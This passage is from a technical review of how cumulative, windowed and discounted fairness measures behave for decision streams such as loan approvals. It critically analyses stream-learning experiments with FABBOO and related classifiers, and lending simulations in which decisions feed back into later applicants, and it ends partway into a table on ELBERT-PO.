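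### Temporal discrimination

Dividing by the number of applicants at each step gives people unequal weight. If 50 women apply for loans on Monday and five on Saturday, accepting one more woman raises the women's acceptance rate by 2 percentage points on Monday and by 20 on Saturday. A bank that wanted to improve the sum of its daily gaps with as few extra loans as possible would give them to women who applied on days with few female applicants.

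Xu and colleagues call this *temporal discrimination* and show it with the two versions of their loan example. The pooled gap is the same in both, so a bank using it has no reason to prefer one red applicant to another. Measures built from the step gaps give the bank a reason. If the only successful red applicant is the one who applied alone in step 2, the gaps and their squares both add up to zero. If the successful applicant is one of the 100 in step 1, the gaps add up to 0.99 (99 percentage points) and their squares to 1.0001.

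This argument is strongest against measures that weight every step equally. In the loan model of Wen and colleagues, the same person faces a decision at every step, so the number of applicants never changes and it doesn't matter whether the division comes before or after the sum. The problem appears when someone applies such a measure to a stream where the number of applicants varies from day to day.

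The Long-term Benefit Rate also weights decisions unequally unless $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a decision at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at step 0. In the loan example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the effect is tiny: the bias is 97.9 points if the successful red applicant came in step 1 and 98.0 points if she came in step 2.

An auditor usually cannot weight the steps so that every applicant counts equally and still compare men and women who applied at the same time. If each step is a week, counting everyone in a group equally requires weighting each week in proportion to the number of applicants from that group. One set of weights can do this for both men and women only if they spread their applications over the weeks in the same way.

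Otherwise, the pooled gap weights individuals equally but allows a composition effect, while an average of the weekly gaps avoids the composition effect but weights individuals unequally. A reasonable compromise is to weight each weekly gap by the number of women who applied that week. This counts every woman equally and avoids the composition effect, although the men still have unequal weights.

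### How much of the past to keep

When a measure pools the full history of decisions, each new decision has less influence than the one before. After 10,000 women have applied, one more decision can change their pooled rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

A *sliding window* counts only the most recent decisions, such as the last thousand. This takes more storage than counting over the full history, because the program must keep every decision in the window to subtract the oldest when a new one arrives. The gap can also change just because an old decision drops out.

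A simpler method resets the counters to zero at the start of each period. *Towards Responsible AI* compares this with carrying the totals forward, for an employer who tolerates a gap of 20 points. Suppose the employer hires 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B in the first period, then 20 of 50 from A and 35 of 50 from B in the second. The gaps, measured as A's hiring rate minus B's, are 20 and −30 points. The second period exceeds the limit if the counters are reset, but not if the totals are carried forward, because the employer has then hired 50 of 100 from A and 55 of 100 from B, a gap of −5 points.

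*Past discounting* reduces the weight of old decisions gradually. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, developed it for sharing out resources among individuals. Person $i$ receives a benefit $u_i^t$ at step $t$, and a memory $Z_i^t$ summarises what that person has received so far. The additive rule is

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

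where $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the memory contains only the current step, and at 1 it is the full total. A second rule produces an average. It keeps a discounted count of the steps, $d_t = 1 + \gamma_p d_{t-1}$ with $d_0 = 0$, and moves the old average part of the way towards the newest benefit:

$$Z_i^t = Z_i^{t-1} + \frac{u_i^t - Z_i^{t-1}}{d_t}.$$

A bank could apply the additive rule to its four counters by multiplying the old values of $A$, $N$, $B$ and $M$ by $\gamma_p$ each week, adding the new figures, and then dividing. The Long-term Benefit Rate discounts in the opposite direction, giving *later* decisions less weight.

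Rates avoid one difficulty that Kumar and Yeoh raise about totals. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. An allocator that remembers all past totals might give Bob most of the resources until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. An acceptance rate doesn't count Bob's absence as ten refusals, because its denominator excludes people who haven't applied.

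The *half-life* is the number of steps after which a decision has lost half its weight, $\ln(1/2)/\ln \gamma_p$. Kumar and Yeoh also define an effective window of $1/(1-\gamma_p)$ steps, the sum of all the weights. Decisions older than this window still carry weight. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, the window is 100 steps, and older decisions carry 37% of the total weight.

The table shows what this means for a bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants per step and acceptance rates near 50%. The third column gives the standard deviation of the discounted gap that chance produces after a long run. The last column gives the time until a new 20-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, if the bank was at parity before:

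| $\gamma_p$ | Half-life (steps) | Chance variation | Steps to exceed the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.6 points | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.5 points | 29 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.16 points | 288 |

With a full history, the delay would be a third of the system's age. Discounting makes the delay independent of age, but chance variation then stops falling as the system ages, so a very small persistent gap may never become visible.

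### Why memory matters to a program that learns

Kumar and Yeoh discount the past mainly for computational reasons. A program that learns to allocate resources fairly has to take its memory of the past into account in each decision, and without discounting, that memory keeps taking values that are new to the program.

Their proof is short. If nobody can receive more than $u_{\max}$ in one step, a full total can reach $(t+1)\,u_{\max}$ by step $t$, which grows without limit. Applying the discounted rule repeatedly gives

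$$Z_i^t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_p^{\,t-k} u_i^k \;\le\; u_{\max}\left(1 + \gamma_p + \gamma_p^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}.$$

The bound on a discounted total doesn't depend on $t$. Suppose $u_{\max}$ is 1 and the program rounds each memory to the nearest tenth. After 10,000 steps, a full total can take about 100,000 values per person, while a discounted total with $\gamma_p = 0.99$ can take about 1,000. For ten people, that gives about $10^{50}$ possible combinations of full totals and $10^{30}$ of discounted totals.

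Averaging the full history doesn't solve the problem. The average stays between 0 and $u_{\max}$, but updating it requires the number of steps so far, which keeps growing. In the discounted average, $d_t$ never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, and the weight of the newest step approaches $1-\gamma_p$ instead of shrinking towards zero. A pooled acceptance rate has the same problem as the full average, because its four counters grow for as long as people apply.

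This argument depends on rounding. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can reproduce a measure exactly only if the measure takes finitely many values and a finite automaton, a simple type of machine, can recognise which histories lead to each value. A discounted total stays within bounds but can still take infinitely many values, so in general a finite memory cannot reproduce it exactly either. Alamdari and colleagues add that in practice a system may not run long enough for this limitation to matter.

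Kumar and Yeoh tested their claim with a simulation in which ten people compete for two indivisible items at each step. Each item gives its recipient a random benefit between 0 and 1, or between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged people. A program that maximised only total benefit would keep choosing those two. The researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train a program to allocate the items, with 90% of the reward's weight on fairness. They measured fairness either as the worst-off person's total benefit (egalitarian welfare) or as the product of everyone's totals (Nash welfare).

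The experiments compared full memory, no memory and three discount factors on episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, with ten runs of each. The program without memory produced high inequality throughout. The program with full memory did well on episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the one without memory. The discounted versions learned at every length. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while egalitarian welfare needed 0.99, probably because its reward changes only when the worst-off person's total changes.

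The experiment supports the explanation fairly well, but not completely. Every program trained for a million steps, enough for only 100 of the longest episodes, though the same limit applied to the discounted versions. More seriously, the memory also determines the reward. Under Nash welfare with full memory, the product reaches $10^{20}$ once each of the ten people has a total of 100, and rewards that large could disrupt learning by themselves. Egalitarian welfare doesn't have this problem, and full memory failed there too.

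An auditor can still use the full history, because this only requires keeping four counters. The difficulty arises when a program must learn how to act from the counters' values.

### When to read the measure

The result of a cumulative measure can also depend on when the auditor checks it. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, then country B gets the same for the next two. In the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the first plan B has received none after two months.

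Cumulative parity can be measured on four schedules. *Long-term fairness* is measured once, at the end. *Periodic fairness* is measured at regular intervals, such as every month. *Anytime fairness* is measured at every step, and *bounded fairness* whenever some condition holds, for instance after each million doses. In the vaccine example, every measurement covers all deliveries so far, so a monthly measurement does not show parity for that month alone.

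Cano and colleagues use periodic readings because regulators often assess fairness every quarter or every year. Their requirement applies to the whole record at the end of each period, because checking the periods separately could miss a gap. In their example, which is similar to the two-step loan case, two periods of $T$ decisions both have a gap of zero, but the pooled gap is $1 - 2/T$, or 96 percentage points when $T$ is 50.

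An auditor with several readings still has to combine them. Alamdari and colleagues suggest an average, a discounted sum or the worst reading, among other options. If each reading gives only the size of the imbalance, the combined score can't show whether the same side was behind every time. They therefore also define a running tally for each participant, which adds up how far that participant was above or below the mean at each reading. Under the first vaccine plan, A and B end with equal quantities, but the tally still reflects B's wait: A is ahead of the mean by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses, so A's total is 40,000 and B's is −40,000.

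A requirement that is checked frequently needs a delay before it first applies. *Energy Shields for Fairness* gives the example of a target acceptance rate between 60% and 70%. After four candidates, the only possible rates are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, none of which meets the target. The paper therefore sets a *burn-in* time, before which the requirement doesn't apply. The early decisions still count in later checks.

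Another reason for a burn-in period is that early gaps can arise by chance. If a bank accepts men and women at the same true rate of 50%, about 190 people from each group have to apply before a single check has a 95% chance of showing a gap in acceptance rates of less than 10 percentage points. Checking the gap at every later step would require a longer burn-in, because each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. Choosing the length is also a value judgement, because the parity requirement protects nobody during the burn-in. *Energy Shields for Fairness* mentions a college admissions task force that might wait two years before evaluating a new system.

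The same paper distinguishes *running fairness*, which requires every reading after the burn-in to stay within a tolerated range, from *limit fairness*, which requires the measure to settle eventually within a narrower one. For example, an advertising platform might let the share for one of two companies vary between 40% and 60% but want it to approach 50% over time. A single reading outside the tolerated range after the burn-in violates running fairness, but no finite record can prove a violation of limit fairness, because later decisions could always bring the share back within the narrower range.

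### One stream under every measure

Suppose the bank makes these decisions over three weeks:

| Week | Approvals, men | Approvals, women | Gap in that week | Gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 | 0 | 12.7 points |
| 3 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 40 | −15 points | 10 points |

The next table uses a discount factor of 0.5, which is unrealistically low but makes the effect easy to see. The measures that discount later weeks give weeks 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and past discounting reverses the order of these weights. The Long-term Benefit Rate uses the actual counts instead of expected values.

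| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term gap, week 3 | 4/20 − 14/40 | −15 points |
| Cumulative gap | 60/120 − 40/100 | 10 points |
| Cumulative gap with $l = 1$ | 60/121 − 40/101 | 9.98 points |
| Missing acceptances for women | 100 × 0.5 − 40 | 10 |
| Difference in number of loans | 60 − 40 | 20 |
| Sum of weekly gaps | 10 + 0 − 15 | −5 points |
| Sum of squared weekly gaps | 0.01 + 0 + 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
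| Sum of weekly gaps, later weeks discounted | 10 + 0 − 3.75 | 6.25 points |
| The same sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$ | 6.25 × 0.5 | 3.1 points |
| Difference in Long-term Benefit Rate | 53/95 − 21.5/50 | 12.8 points |
| Gap in a two-week sliding window | 12/40 − 30/80 | −7.5 points |
| Gap from past-discounted counters | 20/50 − 24.5/65 | 2.3 points |
| Past-discounted average of weekly gaps | (2.5 + 0 − 15)/1.75 | −7.1 points |
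| Cumulative gap, read only at the end | after week 3 | 10 points |
| Cumulative gap, read every two weeks | after week 2 | 12.7 points |
| Cumulative gap, worst of the weekly readings | after week 2 | 12.7 points |
| Cumulative gap, read once 100 women have applied | after week 3 | 10 points |

The two past-discounted measures use the same decisions and discount factor, but women are behind in one and men in the other. This is due to the composition effect: two thirds of the men applied in week 1, when the bank was most lenient, while 80% of the women applied later. The schedule of checks also matters, because with a tolerance of 11 points the bank passes a single check at the end but fails a weekly one.

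## Experiments on data streams with learning classifiers

The examples so far took the bank's decisions as given. But a bank may use a program that keeps learning from new cases, so its acceptance rates change as it learns. Its designer can program it to correct either the recent gap or the cumulative one. Iosifidis and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2021 and concluded that cumulative correction was better, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this than its headline figures suggest.

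The experiments used a *test-then-train* set-up, also called prequential evaluation. People's records arrive one at a time. The program first predicts a person's outcome, such as whether she will repay a loan, and a favourable prediction counts as an acceptance. It then receives the true outcome and updates its model before the next record arrives. Every prediction therefore tests the program on someone it has not yet learned from.

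### How FABBOO works

FABBOO stands for "fairness and class imbalance-aware boosting". In the main experiments it combined 20 decision trees. These trees grow as records arrive, without storing the records, and replace branches that have become inaccurate. Their weighted vote gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the program normally accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5.

FABBOO extends this boosting method with a correction for *class imbalance*, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. It keeps a running share of favourable outcomes, $W^+$, and of unfavourable ones, $W^-$, and discounts older outcomes by a factor $\lambda$. When it trains the trees, it divides the weight of a favourable example by $1 + (W^+ - W^-)$ and the weight of an unfavourable one by $1 - (W^+ - W^-)$. If 20% of outcomes are favourable, the divisors are 0.4 and 1.6. Each favourable example then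 counts four times as much as an unfavourable one, which gives both outcomes the same total weight.

FABBOO also monitors the cumulative gap after every decision, using the pooled formula with the constant $l$. When the gap exceeds the tolerance, it calculates how many acceptances women are missing and lowers the threshold for women. To choose the new threshold, it keeps a sliding window of recent women whose true outcome was favourable (2,000 in the main experiments) and ranks those it wrongly refused by score. If women are missing five acceptances and the fifth-highest score is 0.42, the threshold for women becomes 0.42, while the threshold for men stays at 0.5. The new threshold affects only later applicants, so it won't produce exactly five extra acceptances, but FABBOO can adjust it again as the gap changes.

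A real bank could not run this procedure as described, because it never learns which of the women it refused would have repaid. Researchers can avoid this problem by using datasets that record everyone's outcome.

### The 2021 experiment

Iosifidis and colleagues used nine datasets. Three had a time order: Loan (whether borrowers repaid), NYPD (police data), and a synthetic stream with five concept drifts. The other six had no natural order, so the researchers shuffled each one ten times and averaged the results. The six included Adult and KDD, two census datasets used to predict whether someone has a high income, and Compas, used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

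FABBOO's main competitors were:

- FAHT (Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree), a single decision tree. When it chooses a question to split people on, it considers how much the split reduces the parity gap as well as how well it separates the outcomes.
- Massaging, which works on chunks of 1,000 records. If it finds discrimination in a chunk, it swaps some of the outcome labels and retrains the model on the altered data.
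- CFBB (Chunk Fair Balanced Boosting), a version of FABBOO that measures the gap over a chunk of 1,000 records instead of the full history.

CFBB matters most here because it is supposed to differ from FABBOO only in its memory. The table gives the cumulative gap in percentage points for five of the datasets, with *balanced accuracy* in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of favourable cases that the program accepts and the share of unfavourable cases that it refuses. A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

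| Dataset | FABBOO | CFBB | FAHT | Massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 (76%) | 17.0 (62%) | 16.8 (73%) | 23.7 (73%) |
| KDD | 0.01 (79%) | 3.3 (76%) | 3.0 (63%) | 8.0 (61%) |
| Compas | 1.8 (64%) | 0.8 (56%) | 23.2 (64%) | 50.2 (65%) |
| Loan | 3.2 (67%) | −6.4 (68%) | −0.3 (66%) | 52.1 (67%) |
| Synthetic | 0.2 (68%) | 12.3 (58%) | 8.3 (57%) | 15.3 (62%) |
| Average size of gap, all nine | 0.66 | 5.18 | 6.28 | 19.81 |

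FABBOO had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 71%, and by far the smallest average gap. But on Loan, one of only two streams of real data in time order, FAHT came much closer to parity, with balanced accuracy about one point lower. Compas and Loan together account for more than four fifths of FABBOO's total gap.

On Loan, Massaging, a method for reducing discrimination, had a gap of 52.1 points, while OSBoost, the boosting method that FABBOO extends and that ignores fairness, had a gap of 5.6. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute Massaging's result to its restriction to a single chunk, but that restriction alone doesn't explain why the gap would be nine times as large.

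Some of the datasets also fit poorly with the idea of a favourable decision. In Compas, NYPD and a dataset called Default, the listed positive outcomes are reoffending, a felony and a missed payment. Equal rates of these predictions can be used to test whether an algorithm works, but they are weak evidence of equal access to a benefit.

### Does the comparison with CFBB isolate the effect of memory?

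Iosifidis and colleagues scored every program by the cumulative gap, which FABBOO monitors and corrects directly. CFBB has a different target, so the scoring favours FABBOO. A fairer test would also have reported each program's gaps within chunks.

Those figures could have shown a drawback of cumulative correction, which is that it can create a short-term gap in the other direction. Suppose FABBOO has decided on 10,000 men and 10,000 women and has a cumulative gap of half a point, so that it has accepted 50 fewer women than men. If it makes up the difference over the next 1,000 women, while deciding on 1,000 men at the usual rate, the cumulative gap falls to zero, but the gap for that period is −5 points, in women's favour.

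Shuffling a dataset spreads men and women evenly over the stream, apart from chance, so the composition effect is close to zero and the cumulative gap is close to an average of the gaps within chunks. CFBB's cumulative gap on the shuffled Adult dataset was 17 points, so its gaps within chunks must also have averaged about 17 points. CFBB therefore achieved neither cumulative parity nor the short-term parity it was designed to achieve, so the Adult result can't show that short-term parity lets discrimination accumulate.

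CFBB also had low balanced accuracy. On Adult it accepted 98.7% of the high earners, but its balanced accuracy of 61.6% implies that it also accepted about 75% of everyone else. Since a quarter of the people in the dataset were high earners, it must have accepted about 81% of applicants overall, compared with 31% for FABBOO by the same calculation. CFBB's balanced accuracy was even lower, below 60%, on Compas, Default, NYPD and the synthetic stream.

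These acceptance rates suggest that the two programs differ in more than memory. FABBOO moves the threshold only for women and does not use it to train the trees. If CFBB differed only in how it measured the gap, the two programs would make identical decisions about men. Yet CFBB accepted men more often than women on Adult, so it must have accepted more than 81% of men, whereas FABBOO accepted about 31%. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute CFBB's poor accuracy to its adjusting the threshold only once per chunk, but a late change to the women's threshold would not affect the men. Some other difference between the programs must have been involved, and it may also have caused part of the gap.

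The published figures make CFBB look closer to parity than it was on the shuffled datasets, because they average ten gaps that can be positive or negative, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. On Compas, a typical run of CFBB was further from parity than a typical run of FABBOO, even though CFBB's average gap was smaller. The standard deviation between shuffles was 3.6 points for CFBB and 0.8 for FABBOO. On Default, CFBB's average gap was only −2.4 points, but the standard deviation was 12.6.

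The experiment is good evidence that FABBOO can hold the cumulative gap near zero on data of this kind, but it only weakly supports the claim that CFBB did worse because of the difference in memory length.

### Parity from refusing nearly everyone

A program that refuses everyone has a parity gap of zero. The gap can't exceed the higher of the two groups' acceptance rates, so a program that accepts no more than 1% of either group has a gap of at most 1 percentage point.

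Class imbalance makes it easy to achieve a small parity gap by accident. In the KDD data, only about 6% of people have high incomes, so a program that predicts a low income for everyone is right 94% of the time. A program trained to maximise overall accuracy will tend towards that prediction, which shrinks its parity gap. Iosifidis and colleagues describe the same problem for fixed datasets in their work on AdaFair, where a program can equalise its error rates by getting nearly all the rare cases wrong in both groups.

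FAHT's results on NYPD are an extreme example. Its cumulative gap in the 2021 experiment was less than a tenth of a point, but it identified only 0.4% of the felony cases. OSBoost identified 6% and had a gap of 0.75 points. CFBB, by contrast, classified almost every case as a felony. FABBOO had a gap of 0.02 points and identified 51% of the felonies, so its near-parity can't be dismissed as the result of giving almost every case the same label.

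A less obvious case comes from Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, who ran FAHT again on KDD. They reported both the difference between the groups' acceptance rates and the percentage by which the women's rate fell short of the men's, which together determine the rates themselves:

| | Men | Women | Parity gap | Women's shortfall relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual high incomes in KDD | 10.2% | 2.5% | 7.6 points | 75% |
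| FAHT's acceptances | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 points | 74% |

FAHT cut the gap in acceptance rates by more than two thirds, but it did so by accepting far fewer people of both sexes, and women's chances relative to men's barely changed. A cumulative measure does not reveal this, because pooling many small gaps produces another small gap.

Researchers can check for this problem by comparing a program with a crude baseline. In *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) took an ordinary model and replaced its prediction with the most common answer for a random share of people. Doing this for half the people halves the expected parity gap, although the model was not trained to be fair. They measured accuracy and the parity gap over all the predictions in a stream, and found that FAHT often did worse than this baseline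 on Adult, on a larger census dataset and on Compas.

*Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) built a similar baseline by giving the same answer to 10% of people, then 20%, and so on up to everyone. The paper's own method, FS², offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than this baseline in 79% of comparisons, compared with 58% for FABBOO and 32% for FAHT.

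### How much memory helps under concept drift

FABBOO measures the gap over its full history but sets the threshold from a sliding window. Iosifidis and colleagues tested window lengths from 500 to 10,000 examples. They generated streams in which the drift was sudden, gradual, or gradual and later reversed. They also varied the amount of bias in the data over time to make the task harder.

Shorter windows produced smaller cumulative gaps. After the sudden change, only the window of 500 did better than the others, because the longer windows never discarded all the examples from before it. The windows differed more under gradual drift. Windows of 1,000 and 2,000 could discard the outdated examples, but windows of 5,000 or more could not. The longer windows gave slightly better predictions.

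This finding doesn't support short-term parity, because the window in these tests determined only how FABBOO chose its threshold. The gap it was meant to close always covered the whole stream. If the model has changed, the scores of people it refused long ago poorly predict how many people a new threshold will admit, so a program may need to use only recent scores to meet a cumulative target.

The correction for class imbalance also needed a limited memory. When the favourable outcome changed from rare to common and back, a value of $\lambda$ close to 1 left the weights out of date, while a very low value made them fluctuate. Iosifidis and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 0.9, an effective window of 2 to 10 examples.

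Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for FS², which generates artificial examples to balance the training data. Smaller windows usually gave fairer results and worse predictions, and lengthening the window beyond 2,000 made no difference.

Their measure of the cumulative gap has a decay factor $\lambda$. At each step they calculate the pooled gap over the full history, multiply it by $1-\lambda$, and add $\lambda$ times the previous value of the measure. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is the ordinary cumulative gap. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to earlier values of that gap so, unlike past discounting, it makes the measure react even more slowly to a recent change.

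### Later experiments

Several later studies reran FABBOO, and most confirmed its small overall gap. On Adult, the gap was 0.18 points in the 2021 experiment and 0.19 in Lammers and colleagues' experiment. It was 0.25 in Badar and Fisichella (2024), *Fair-CMNB*, and 0.33 in Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024), *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*.

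Badar and Fisichella compared FABBOO with FAHT and Massaging on eight of the same data sources. FABBOO's gap was between 0.03 and 1.03 points, while Massaging's ranged from 3 to 51. FAHT again had a smaller gap than FABBOO on Loan (0.12 points against 0.75). FABBOO no longer had the best results, because Fair-CMNB, a new method based on a simple probabilistic classifier, had a smaller gap and a higher balanced accuracy on all eight datasets.

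The results of Wang and colleagues fit less well. They measured cumulative gaps of 2 to 9 points for FABBOO on four streams. On their synthetic stream, its gap was 9 points, slightly worse than FAHT's 8. On NYPD, where both studies used gender as the protected characteristic, they found a gap of 7 points for FABBOO, compared with 0.02 in the 2021 study. The extra averaging in their formula is unlikely to explain this, because an average of readings near zero is also near zero. Different settings or a different implementation could be responsible. The discrepancy is notable because Wenbin Zhang was an author of both studies.

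In later tests by Amarasinghe and colleagues, FABBOO had the smallest gap of all the methods on five of six datasets, but the lowest accuracy on all six. Their use of overall accuracy exaggerates the loss where favourable outcomes are rare. On a version of the census data, FABBOO's accuracy was 88%, but refusing everyone would have been more accurate. The loss is harder to explain this way on a Dutch dataset, where an ordinary decision tree for streams had a gap of 36 points and 81% accuracy, while FABBOO had a gap of 0.06 points and 71% accuracy.

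Lammers and colleagues also measured other kinds of fairness. When FABBOO aimed for statistical parity on Adult, it achieved it almost exactly, but acceptance rates among people who actually had high incomes differed by 18 points between men and women. When it aimed for equal opportunity instead, that difference fell to 2 points, but the parity gap rose to 18. This happens because about 30% of men and 11% of women in the data have high incomes. The version that aimed for parity also scored badly on a measure of how much its predictions depended on a person's recorded sex when everything else stayed the same, at 30% compared with 8.5% for the version that aimed for equal opportunity.

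There is much less evidence on gaps within windows. Amarasinghe and colleagues' method, EMOSAM, measures the gap in each window of 1,000 records. If it detects a rising trend over recent windows, it searches for new weights for the applicants' characteristics that improve both accuracy and fairness. They plotted the gaps for the first 30 windows of the Dutch data, where EMOSAM had smaller gaps than a similar program that didn't account for fairness. They did not plot FABBOO's gaps in the same windows. EMOSAM's average gap over the whole dataset was 27 points, but it was designed to balance the gap against accuracy rather than eliminate it, so this result doesn't show whether monitoring by window is inferior.

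None of these studies reran CFBB or compared cumulative and windowed gaps for both types of program. They confirm that FABBOO usually meets its target, but they do not test the 2021 claim about short-term correction.

Lammers and colleagues tested FABBOO only on shuffled versions of Adult and KDD, because they could not find suitable datasets that combined class imbalance, disparities between groups and change over time. In a later preprint, *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning* (2025), Lammers, Vaquet and colleagues criticise the field for mostly judging programs by the fairness score that each was built to optimise. They propose generating new streams from causal relationships extracted from existing fairness datasets, so that researchers can control the drift, the class imbalance and the type of bias. With such a stream, a researcher could make men and women apply at different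 times, which random shuffling rules out, and then measure how far short-term and cumulative correction diverge.

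## Simulations in which decisions change later applicants

In the stream-learning experiments, the same people arrived in the same order whatever the program decided. A real bank's decisions, however, partly determine who applies next and with what credit record. Borrowers who repay get a higher credit score and a better chance of another loan, while those who default get a lower score and may never get another loan. A bank can't try two policies on the same people, so research on this feedback relies heavily on simulations.

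### When a parity rule helps or harms

Suppose a bank earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 5 when one defaults. Repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Apart from the assumption about refusals, these are the figures that Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use in one of their simulations. If an applicant would repay with probability $p$, a loan has these expected results:

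$$\text{profit} = p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5, \qquad \text{score change} = 75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150.$$

The bank breaks even when $p$ is 5/6, or 83%. The borrower's expected score change is zero when $p$ is 2/3, or 67%.

| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.5 | +18.75 |
| 50% | −2 | −37.5 |

A bank that cared only about immediate profit would lend to people with a 90% chance of repayment and refuse the rest. Jabbari and Wang use the term "investment candidates" for people such as those with a 75% chance, because lending to them loses the bank money now but tends to raise their scores. A loan to someone with a 50% chance, on average, loses the bank money and lowers the borrower's score. If a default cost the bank only 1 unit, it would profit from lending to anyone with a chance above 50%, including people whose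 scores would tend to fall as a result.

Now suppose 100 women apply, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. Without a parity rule, the bank accepts 20 of them. A parity rule makes it accept women at the same rate as men, and it complies by lending to more women, starting with the most creditworthy. The effect on women depends on how high the men's rate is:

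| Women's acceptance rate | Average change in women's scores | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no rule) | +10.5 | – |
| 40% | +14.25 | Helps |
| 50% | +10.5 | Makes no difference |
| 78% | 0 | Stops women's scores from rising |
| 90% | −4.5 | Lowers women's scores |

The rule helps women while the extra loans go mainly to investment candidates, and harms them once enough of the loans go to people who will probably default. The parity gap is zero in every row but the first, so an auditor who sees only the gap can't tell these cases apart. The bank could also comply by refusing more men. Women's scores would then change exactly as they would have without the rule, and some creditworthy men would lose the chance to raise theirs.

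In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues analysed one round of lending with this kind of feedback, in which a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it. They found that statistical parity and equal opportunity can both leave a disadvantaged group no better off, or worse off than if the bank had maximised profit. A profit-maximising bank avoids lowering scores as long as its lending standard is stricter than the one at which loans start to hurt borrowers. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated lending and other decisions over many steps. They concluded that neither a static analysis nor a single round of feedback is enough to predict the long-term consequences.

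These results show that parity at each step can fail to protect a disadvantaged group later. Whether it does harm depends on how likely the additional borrowers are to repay, so the results don't establish that it usually does.

### Training a program on a cumulative ratio

Researchers usually model such systems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some *state*, for instance the credit scores of the population and of the current applicant. The bank takes an *action*, such as approving a loan, and receives a *reward*, such as profit. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less.

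This search works because a total breaks up into steps. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

This relation, called the Bellman equation, lets a program evaluate a decision without revisiting the whole history. A cumulative acceptance rate has no such equation. If a bank has accepted 5 of 10 women and accepts the next one, the rate rises from 50% to 54.5%. If it has accepted 500 of 1,000, the same decision raises the rate only to 50.05%. No fixed reward per acceptance adds up to the cumulative rate, so a program can't learn to equalise cumulative rates from such rewards alone.

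Xu and colleagues solve this problem with a training method called ELBERT-PO. The program maximises the bank's total reward minus a penalty, $\alpha G^2$, where $G$ is the gap between the two groups' Long-term Benefit Rates and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fairness. To improve its policy, the program has to know how a small change in the policy would affect each rate. For a group with expected total acceptances $S$ and expected total applicants $D$, the quotient rule gives

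$$\nabla \frac{S}{D} = \frac{1}{D}\,\nabla S - \frac{S}{D^2}\,\nabla D,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the effect of changing the policy. The ratio is not a sum over steps, but $S$ and $D$ each are, so standard methods can estimate every term on the right.

Suppose the bank expects to accept 40 of 100 women. One more acceptance among the same applicants raises the women's rate by 1/100, or 1 percentage point. One more applicant, with no change in acceptances, lowers it by about 40/100², or 0.4 points. Adding one applicant and accepting her therefore raises the rate by about 0.6 points, close to the exact answer (41/101 is 40.6%).

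The program applies this calculation to individual decisions. Reinforcement learning commonly uses an *advantage*, $A$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. ELBERT-PO calculates separate advantages for the reward, the men's acceptance rate and the women's, and combines them:

$$A^{\text{fair}} = A - 2\alpha G\left(A^{\text{men}} - A^{\text{women}}\right).$$

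If the men's rate is higher, $G$ is positive, and a decision that raises the women's rate earns a bonus, which shrinks as the gap closes. The program runs its current policy in the simulation, estimates the totals, adjusts the policy slightly using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and repeats.

With more than two groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates depends on only two groups at a time, which can make training unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth approximation that involves every group. For five groups, with the setting they used, the approximation equals 16 points when all the rates are identical. This is its minimum, so minimizing it still moves the policy toward equal rates.

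### How well ELBERT-PO worked

Xu and colleagues tested the method in three simulations:

| Simulation | Decision | Rate to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve or refuse each applicant | Share of creditworthy applicants approved |
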